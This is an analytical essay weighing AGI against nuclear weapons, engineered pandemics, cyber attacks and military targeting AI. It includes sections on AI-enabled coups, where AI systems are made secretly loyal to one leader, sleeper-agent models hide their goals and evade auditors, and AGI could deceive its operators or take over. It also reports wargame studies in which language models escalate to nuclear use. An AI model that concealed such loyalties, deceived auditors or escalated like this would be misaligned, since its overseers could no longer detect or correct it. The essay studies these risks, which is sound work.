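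In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder exercise, in which models attacked a well-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but an attacker needs very little skill if they only have to name a target.

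AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

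The evidence that AI can do an attacker's work is much stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones, but a cyber attack would probably kill far fewer people than an engineered pandemic. Breaking into a network does not in itself kill anyone. To cause mass casualties, an attacker would probably have to keep hospitals, water or power out of service for a long time despite operators' efforts to restore them.

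### Taking power without soldiers' consent

Anyone who wants to seize a government by force needs some people to help and many others to stand aside. Soldiers often refuse to take part in a coup, and even dictators depend on troops and officials who could abandon them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing those people. They are writing about AI that surpasses the best experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, both of which are far beyond current systems.

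Someone plotting a coup would not have to automate the whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can win only if the rest of the armed forces do not intervene. A few automated units might therefore be enough to take a capital if human soldiers hesitated, but they would struggle if the soldiers fought back.

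The most direct route is to deploy machines that obey one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine a crisis in which an army hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority. The leader then gives an illegal order and the robots obey. The leader might know in advance that the robots would obey, since it may be possible to test an AI system's response in secret, whereas asking human officers risks betrayal.

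Slow procurement gives some protection against this. Armies often take years to buy a major weapon, which gives legislators and journalists time to ask whom it obeys. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious, but they think competition or war could shorten the process. Procurement therefore protects less in wartime, when a leader can also claim emergency powers more easily.

Developers could instead train military AI to refuse illegal orders. Such a system might be harder to intimidate than a young conscript. But in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and the AI would have to choose between them, possibly after one side has given it false information. Armed forces that fear losing control of AI will also hesitate to buy weapons that can disobey. Rules about whom military AI must obey would have to address both the risk that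 it carries out illegal orders and the risk that it refuses legal ones.

### Hidden loyalties

If the public would not accept an army of machines loyal to one person, someone might build in that loyalty secretly. In Davidson and colleagues' main example, the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass this loyalty to their successors, until one of them controls weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Today such deception is crude and easy to discover, and creating it takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice.

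Auditors may be able to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system before an army buys it. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could inspect the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. Governments should therefore insist on access to the training data. Even with that access, auditors might fail if one company's AI were far better than anything they had.

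Buying from several companies would also help, since a plotter would then have to corrupt several systems. This protection fails if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products. To create a hidden loyalty, the plotter must automate the research, keep the secret, deceive the auditors and then wait for an army to use the result. Because every step must succeed, hidden loyalty seems less likely than open loyalty to a head of state, though people would have less warning of it.

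### Exclusive access

A small group might also take power because it alone had the most capable AI. The group could hack into an army's autonomous weapons, or have robots build weapons in secret. The second plan would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons.

Rival AI companies would make such a lead harder to get. However, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. They also acknowledge evidence that rivals can keep up. Four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold each year, which helps trailing companies catch up.

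Even an enormous lead would not by itself overthrow a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting disaster from concentrated power must explain why the usual means of correcting it would fail. Davidson and colleagues answer partly that these means may be too slow, since antitrust cases often take years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that political institutions with rigid schedules could fall behind as technology accelerates. This is a good reason to doubt that courts could stop an AI company in time, but a government with a loyal human army could send troops to the company's data centres. The factories needed for a secret robot army would also be hard to hide.

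Rival institutions offer much weaker protection against a head of state who already commands the army and can demand exclusive access to AI in the name of national security. Such a leader might not need robots. Many modern leaders who want more power weaken courts and elections from within, and officials can obstruct them by refusing or leaking orders. A leader could replace those officials with obedient AI, and also use AI to watch opponents and enforce laws selectively against them.

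Systems already in use provide evidence for this slower route. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the same features, such as centralised data and weak oversight, can support authoritarian practices under any of these regimes. The systems do not have to be advanced or even accurate. Gradual repression with AI is therefore a present danger, but this evidence does not show that AI could make a ruler impossible to remove.

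### Which danger is greater?

The evidence is better for AI-assisted weapons than for AI-enabled coups. Researchers have measured how models perform in cyber attacks and how much they help novices in a laboratory, though the laboratory results are consistent with a wide range of effects. The argument that AI could enable coups rests mostly on reasoning about machines that do not yet exist. Any estimate of that risk would also have to account for how many people in a position to seize power would want to, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about this.

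The seizure of power could do more harm than an engineered pandemic if permanence counts heavily. Rulers have always needed human supporters, who can desert them, but a ruler with an obedient AI workforce might not need any. If the coup happened in the country that led in AI, its leaders might eventually dominate other countries too. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people within a year, so a planner who counts only deaths should put it first. But the survivors could probably rebuild, while people living under such a ruler might never be able to replace him.

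Governments can reduce the two dangers on different schedules. Screening orders of genetic material for dangerous sequences is useful now, whatever happens with AGI. Safeguards against a coup have to be in place before machines that could carry one out exist, because a leader who already commands those machines can refuse to give them up. Politicians may also find it easier to agree on such safeguards while none of them knows who would end up in control.

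## Are nuclear weapons and today's military AI the greater danger?

Nuclear weapons can already kill hundreds of millions of people, and narrow AI already helps armed forces choose targets. AGI does not yet exist in any strong form. Anyone who calls it the largest military risk has to show that it outweighs these two dangers, or that it makes them much worse.

### Nuclear war

The world had about 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. About 9,600 were in military stockpiles and available for use, and roughly 2,100 were on missiles kept on high alert. Russia and the United States owned nearly 90 percent of the total.

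Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would dim the sun for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated the death toll in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*.

| War | Weapons used | Deaths from the attacks | Deaths from hunger within two years |
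|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller exchange | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger exchange | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia against the United States and its allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that survivors eat just enough to live. They also depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft, which is disputed. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos modelled the smaller India–Pakistan war and found that very little soot would rise that high. The number of deaths from the attacks themselves does not depend on the amount of soot.

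Several false alarms and confrontations could have started such a war. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis, by some accounts, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing him, and a fellow officer talked him out of it.

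Eighty years without a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of war were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of going that long without one. At 4% a year, the chance would be only about 4%, so the record is evidence against very high estimates but is too short to separate 1% from 0.1%. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of war between Russia and the United States would mean 360,000 expected deaths a year, not counting starvation. Estimates of nuclear risk can draw on existing weapons, governments' plans for using them, and past failures of warning systems, while none of the estimates for AGI has a comparable basis.

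### How military AI goes wrong

A target-recommendation system combines phone records, drone video, satellite pictures and other data. It scores people or buildings by how closely they resemble known targets, then passes those with the highest scores to an analyst. Even an accurate system can flag more civilians than fighters, because fighters are usually a small part of the population. Suppose 10,000 of a territory's million adults are fighters, and the system flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians.

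Old data causes other errors, since a phone may have a new owner or a barracks may have become a clinic. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* (2026) mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The article does not attribute the strike to AI. Some targeting experts hope software could prevent errors by checking each target against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd.

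Human review is supposed to catch the mistakes, but AI can produce targets much faster than people can check them. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 48 minutes per target if there are 100 targets, and less than five minutes if there are 1,000. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures are right, it misidentified some 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently.

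Reviewers also come to trust a machine that is usually right, especially when hesitating could get people killed. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board concluded that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software. The Patriot did not use modern AI, but a more accurate system could make this problem worse, because its operators would see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

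The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Under current practice, a person initiates an action, but the new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such a system, an attack no longer needs a person's approval, so it goes ahead if the person monitoring it is too distracted or unsure to veto it. The Straits Times reports that the doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for ethical guidelines, but leaves others to write them. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon has used in operations against Iran, considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

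Autonomous drones can remove human review altogether. Because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, some manufacturers have added software that follows a chosen target over the last stretch of the flight. The pilot still picks the target but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian comes near. A drone that searches an area and picks its own targets can misidentify them without anyone there to notice the mistake.

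These failures can kill thousands of people, but they are unlikely to kill millions soon. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They judged autonomous weapons unlikely to reach it in the near term because of their cost and limits on production. The case for that judgement is slightly weaker now, since Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024. But people piloted nearly all of those, and an attacker would still have to get huge numbers of drones within reach of victims in several regions. Maas and colleagues consider AI far more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons, and outline six scenarios in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces makes escalation more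 likely.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still affect those decisions by summarising intelligence or suggesting options. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced tools that would give commanders options faster, though it said the tools would not select or strike targets on their own. Researchers have therefore tested what language models recommend in a crisis.

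*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Eight fictional nations, all played by copies of the same model, dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each game began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyber attack, and the researchers did not tell the models that it was a simulation. All five models showed some escalation, even from the peaceful start, and arms races were common. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

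Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

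At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

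GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a defence ministry that tested this model only in open-ended games would have thought it remarkably cautious.

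The game's rules explain some of the nuclear use. The player that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought extra gains. The models did not have to govern a ruined country afterwards, so escalation was a good strategy for winning.

A later test that did not reward escalation found much less nuclear use, though it is not a replication because the models did not play against each other. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended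 using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 1% chance of nuclear use, about 27% of games would include it. That is still far below 95%, and the rules of Payne's game probably account for at least part of the difference.

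The models in this later test were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might differ. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. The advice also varied by country. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use.

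Small changes in wording can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models that they were advising the only nuclear power in a board game, where a launch would win at once and nobody could retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, the rates were 40% and 0%. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised that English rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, but launching was always the winning move, so the game is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real attack. It does show how much a recommendation can depend on wording that has nothing to do with the crisis.

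### Would real commanders get the same advice?

A general who consults a model has colleagues, other sources of intelligence and usually time to ask again. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, which could make it safer or more dangerous than the public model. A model in a game also loses nothing if millions die, and its training has included much fiction and Cold War theory in which nuclear war is an ordinary option. Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few to establish precise rates.

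There is also little evidence on how people would have played. Models played both sides of Payne's games, and Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to experts for comparison. They mention an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. A model that recommends force slightly more often than a human adviser could be dangerous even if its advice is usually moderate.

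Some of the aggression is easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can make a model more peaceful, a careless or belligerent user could probably make it more aggressive just as easily. Their result shows that users who want to control the danger can do so in a small model, but this may not hold in the middle of a war.

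### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Ministers and journalists have limited time, and discussing extinction leaves them less of it for problems such as the error rate of a targeting system. Talk of doomsday can also help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and moving the discussion to dangers for which nobody can yet hold them responsible.

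The claim that fear of AGI distracts from present dangers can be tested, at least for public opinion. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, some of whom read headlines about AI as an existential threat. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. Officials with fixed budgets may behave differently. But American intelligence agencies do not mention AGI in their threat assessments, so it has hardly crowded out other threats there. Some work also addresses both present and future risks. For example, testing whether a model stays within its limits is useful whether the model recommends targets now or runs a military campaign in ten years.

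The distraction argument is stronger if AGI will have less effect than the people predicting it expect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of reorganising institutions around them, which they expect to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will keep control through ordinary means such as audits and limits on access. They advise governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure instead of trying to prevent one imagined catastrophe.

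Military history gives some support to the argument that AI will be adopted slowly. Maas and colleagues describe how procurement rules, organisational culture and early accidents slow the adoption of new weapons, and note that most military AI has gone into logistics and training. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret and its dynamics are unusual. Competition may also push armed forces to adopt AI faster than hospitals do, as the new targeting doctrine suggests. And a model can do harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer had used them for that purpose. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform armies overnight, but it offers much less protection against laboratory accidents or theft by a hostile state.

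### Does AGI exceed the nuclear precedent?

Zweibelson (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press. He thinks AGI would be a greater danger than nuclear weapons because a bomb does only what people designed it to do, while AGI could adopt new goals, deceive its operators and turn against them. He also thinks a state without AGI could never catch up with one that had it. In what he calls "phantasmal war", AGI would combine untraceable cyber attacks, financial collapse and convincing fakes until people no longer knew what was real. The victims might not recognise the attack, and an army might never leave its barracks.

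A nuclear arsenal cannot turn on the country that owns it, as an AGI might, but an accidental nuclear war could still destroy that country. The danger comes from sensors, software and frightened people as well as from the bombs. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show that sensors and software can mislead a government without having any intelligence or intent.

The rest of the argument depends on how capable the machine is. Zweibelson uses "AGI" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant field, which is usually called superintelligence. Such a machine, if free to act, could well be more dangerous than any bomb. A machine that only matched people would be a weaker candidate for the largest military risk, because it would still lack factories and a way to find some submarines. Zweibelson supports his claim mainly with predictions by writers such as Nick Bostrom and Leopold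 Aschenbrenner, and with a fictional war in 2030. These show what could follow from superintelligence but give no further reason to expect it.

He also fears that a government might launch a nuclear attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Because AGI would be the motive for such an attack, it is hard to say that one danger exceeds the other.

### AGI as a multiplier

AGI may be dangerous mainly because it makes existing dangers worse. It could make nuclear war more likely, engineered pandemics easier to start and cyber attacks more frequent. The invented figures below illustrate how this affects the ranking of dangers.

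| Danger | Expected deaths a year without AGI | Effect of AGI | Expected deaths a year with AGI | Deaths AGI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1,000,000 | × 1.5 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 200,000 | × 4 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| Cyber attacks | 1,000 | × 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

On average, 1,109,000 fewer people would die each year if nobody built AGI, and 1,500,000 fewer would die if nuclear weapons disappeared instead, so nuclear weapons are the larger danger by this measure. Both figures include the 500,000 deaths from nuclear wars that AGI would cause, because either change would prevent them.

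Surprisingly, a larger effect on nuclear war would not put AGI in first place. If AGI tripled the risk of nuclear war, it would add 2,000,000 deaths by that route, but nuclear weapons would then account for 3,000,000, and the gap between the two would be exactly as wide as before. AGI becomes the larger danger only if:

deaths AGI adds by other routes > deaths from nuclear war without AGI

In the table, the other routes add 609,000 deaths, which is less than the 1,000,000 from nuclear war. If AGI multiplied the risk of pandemics by seven instead of four, these routes would add 1,209,000 deaths, and AGI would rank first. An argument that AGI is the largest risk therefore has to rest on pandemics, loss of control or some other route that does not need nuclear weapons, because showing that AGI endangers nuclear stability is not enough. AGI could also lower some of these risks, for instance by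 exposing false alarms or speeding up vaccines, and its multiplier for those risks would then be less than one.

The multiplier view also leaves out some of what people fear most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as 100 million deaths or a comparable harm. Preventive war fits the table well. But they also include a takeover by misaligned AGI, and a gradual one in which people hand over so many decisions that they lose control, even though each system did what its users asked. In these cases AGI has no existing death toll to multiply, so they would need their own rows, with probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Nuclear war probably comes first for a planner who counts deaths over the next decade, while the case for putting AGI first depends mostly on those extra rows and on how much weight the planner gives to permanence.

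Governments can reduce many of the combined risks without deciding which is greatest. Petrov had a few minutes and enough independence to doubt his instruments. More time to decide and a second source of warning would give officers in his position a better chance of recognising a false alarm, whether it came from sunlight on clouds, a hacked sensor or a wrong AI output given with high confidence.

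## Can ethics usefully come before the science?

Even without knowing anything about future AI, governments could give officers like Petrov more time to judge a warning. Rules for AGI are harder to write, because people must guess what it will do and how it will work. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about rules written before a technology exists. Much of that debate concerned nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, but most of it also applies to AGI.

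### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can avoid harm from a technology only if they know it will do harm and can still change it. In what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, people can change a technology early on but know too little about its effects, and by the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). His example was the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, too many other things depended on the car's existing design for it to be changed easily.

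Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, but he did not give up on control. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the signs he gave of a technology that is hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has at least three of them. He also thought that competition, including between states, narrows the options because rivals try to get ahead on the same path and stop looking for others.

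Croy found a gap in this advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have put a price on monitoring it either. Croy answers that ignorance is rarely so complete. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the first cars, because people already had long experience of cars. He would require only that developers keep some correctable options among those they pursue, not that every technology be easy to correct.

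Brey (2017) distinguishes emerging technologies, which are still mostly in research and development, from entrenched ones, which are widely used and have familiar effects. AGI would be an emerging capability of an industry that is already becoming entrenched, which makes it more like the electric car than the car of 1908. Frontier models already exist, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed one way their successors could go wrong. People therefore know more about AGI than the dilemma assumes, but they have also lost some of the freedom to change course.

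The dilemma also assumes that society survives long enough to learn. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into economic and social life. Waiting to learn worked for smog, which got worse over decades. But if AGI made a disarming nuclear strike possible, or escaped control permanently, the first clear evidence might arrive too late to act on, so waiting is a much worse policy for such harms than it was for cars.

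### Is it a waste of moral attention?

The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann makes the best-known case against early ethics in *If and Then* (2007). He was writing about proposals to enhance human beings with nanotechnology, but he meant his criticism to apply more widely. He describes arguments that begin with "if" and a remote possibility, start treating that possibility as fact, and end with "then" and a duty to act now. One of his examples starts with the reasonable thought that if people could conquer ageing, withholding the cure might amount to murder. It ends with the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

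His first main complaint is that this reasoning is credulous, since it treats a forecast as established because somebody has made it. His second is that it directs ethical concern, which he calls a scarce resource, to things that may never happen, while technologies already in use get too little. Grunwald quotes a later complaint by Nordmann and Arie Rip that nanoethics focused too much on thought-reading devices and neglected gradual developments that mattered more.

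Nordmann does not object to all thinking about the future. He approves of how people approached global warming, because they first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He says nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a flooded world.

Enough time has passed to check two of Nordmann's examples. At a workshop on links between brains and computers, participants noted that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and suggested that if this rate of improvement continued, they might communicate as fast as people speak by 2020. Nordmann thought this extrapolation baseless. In 2023 two American teams reported patients with brain implants communicating at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but not absurd. But Nordmann was right to insist that such devices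 do not read thoughts, since the implants decode attempts to speak.

Nordmann's other example is AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility that such machines will exist. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible". He replied that being unsure whether something is impossible is no reason to take it seriously, and that Bostrom was making doubters prove their case. Yet AI researchers' median forecast is now 2047, three years before Bostrom's date. They may be wrong, but if ethicists had followed a rule against studying incredible subjects, they would have ignored human-level AI for two decades.

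Nordmann also offers a test that gives a different result. He says one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it underwrites research that somebody is funding now. AGI passes easily, since several companies raise money with the stated aim of building it. Under his preferred kind of ethics, the next questions are how credible the companies' promises are, which acknowledged problem AGI would solve, and why anyone should accept the changes it brings. A defence ministry can usefully ask these questions before AGI exists.

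The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever would protect or create the most value, even if it is not the most likely or immediate problem. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. She also argued that excluding overly speculative scenarios from ethics would leave scientific progress without guidance.

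Roache is right that probability alone cannot settle where attention should go, just as the most likely danger does not always deserve the most money. But her approach needs some estimate of the probability, and anyone can win a comparison by imagining a large enough disaster. Nordmann's demand for evidence is a useful defence against that. Ethical concern also seems less scarce than he assumed, at least among the public, since headlines about extinction did not make readers worry less about present harms.

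Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues that speculation can also bring out values that people would otherwise overlook and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. One such question is whom a robot soldier should obey if the president and the courts disagree. No current weapon requires an answer, but an army that has considered the question will write better contracts.

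### Filling a vacuum

The case for starting early owes much to the American philosopher James Moor, whose *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) defined the field partly as formulating and justifying policies for the use of computers. New technology lets people do things they could not do before, and there is often no policy on whether they should. *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* uses Moor's term for these gaps, "policy vacuums". The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine leaves one because it calls for ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply them. In practice, the first users fill such a gap with their habits.

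Moor thought that policies were often missing because the relevant concepts were confused. If a rival's AI agent copies itself onto a neutral country's servers, a state must decide whether that is an attack, espionage or an accident before it can decide how to respond. Lawyers and philosophers can work on this question before the agent exists. In a 2005 paper on emerging technologies, Moor argued that ethical problems multiply as a technology spreads and its social effects grow. He wanted ethicists to work alongside scientists throughout a technology's development and keep revising their conclusions, rather than produce a complete code in advance. *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025) credits the 2005 paper with setting the agenda for a field that had mostly reacted to mature technologies.

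Moor left open how anyone could know enough to begin. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, suggests two ways. The generic approach considers only features that nearly every version of the technology will share. For instance, nuclear energy was going to produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. The forecasting approach tries to predict particular devices and uses. It reveals many more problems, but some will never arise. Brey prefers forecasting as far as the forecasts are reliable, and he divides the work into three levels.

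| Level | What ethicists examine | Brey's example | A military example for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Features of the whole field | Nuclear energy leaves waste | Training rewards a score that only approximates what people want |
| Artefact | A type of device or procedure | Nerve gas weapons cause horrible agony | An agent that breaks into networks |
| Application | A particular use in a particular setting | A power plant ignores its neighbours' concerns about pollution | The agent attacks a target whose network also serves a hospital |

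Brey would ask engineers about the technology and consult wider panels of experts, including historians and sociologists, about devices and uses. Early ethics is safest at the technology level, but perhaps not most valuable there. He thinks the fundamental moral issues of nuclear technology, such as waste, probably matter less than the specific ones about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

Moral views can change along with the technology. Brey discusses a method from Marianne Boenink and colleagues meant to predict such changes. Privacy, for example, might come to matter less in a society where personal information is everywhere. If so, an early rule may express values that later generations do not hold. Brey objects that predicting which controversies will arise is different from working out which ones ought to. Even if we could predict that officers who have always worked with automated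 targeting would see human review as an old-fashioned nuisance, the prediction would not show that they were right.

### Wrong, ignored or harmful?

People who doubt early rules often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the rules will be wrong because nobody can foresee the technology. *The Invisible Future* cites a physicist's 1940 prediction of atomic power in the home, and blames errors like this on forecasters who look at the technology and forget the society around it. The second is that states will ignore the rules. This is a political problem, since even a well-designed rule can fail if no government wants to be bound by it. The third is that the rules will do harm, perhaps by blocking a useful defence or by persuading people that a danger is under control when it isn't.

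Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. A rule that everyone ignores cannot block a useful defence, though it can still create false confidence. A badly aimed rule does little harm if governments can easily drop it. The Collingridge dilemma gives a reason to expect that early rules will be wrong and that late ones will be ignored, so it does not by itself favour waiting.

A small model with invented numbers helps to show how the claims interact. An early rule has a 0.3 chance of being well aimed and a 0.6 chance of adoption. A late rule is much more likely to be well aimed, at 0.8, but has only a 0.1 chance of adoption, because by then some states have built forces around the technology. A rule that is both well aimed and adopted is worth 100, and any other rule is worth nothing. The expected values are:

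early: 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18

late: 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8

The early rule is better here even though it will probably be wrong. Waiting becomes better if the late rule's chance of adoption is above 22.5%, because 0.8 × 0.225 × 100 equals the early rule's value of 18. Governments that fail to adopt an early rule can also try again later. Early adoption fails 40% of the time, so this second chance adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to the early rule's value, provided that the first failure does not make later adoption less likely.

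Governments may sign an early rule because they don't have to give anything up yet, then break it once they see what the technology can do. Assuming they always obey late rules, the early rule keeps its advantage only if they obey it more than 44% of the time (8 ÷ 18).

So far a badly aimed rule has cost nothing. Let it cost c whenever governments adopt it. An early rule is adopted and badly aimed with a chance of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a late one with a chance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The values become:

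early: 18 − 0.42c

late: 8 − 0.02c

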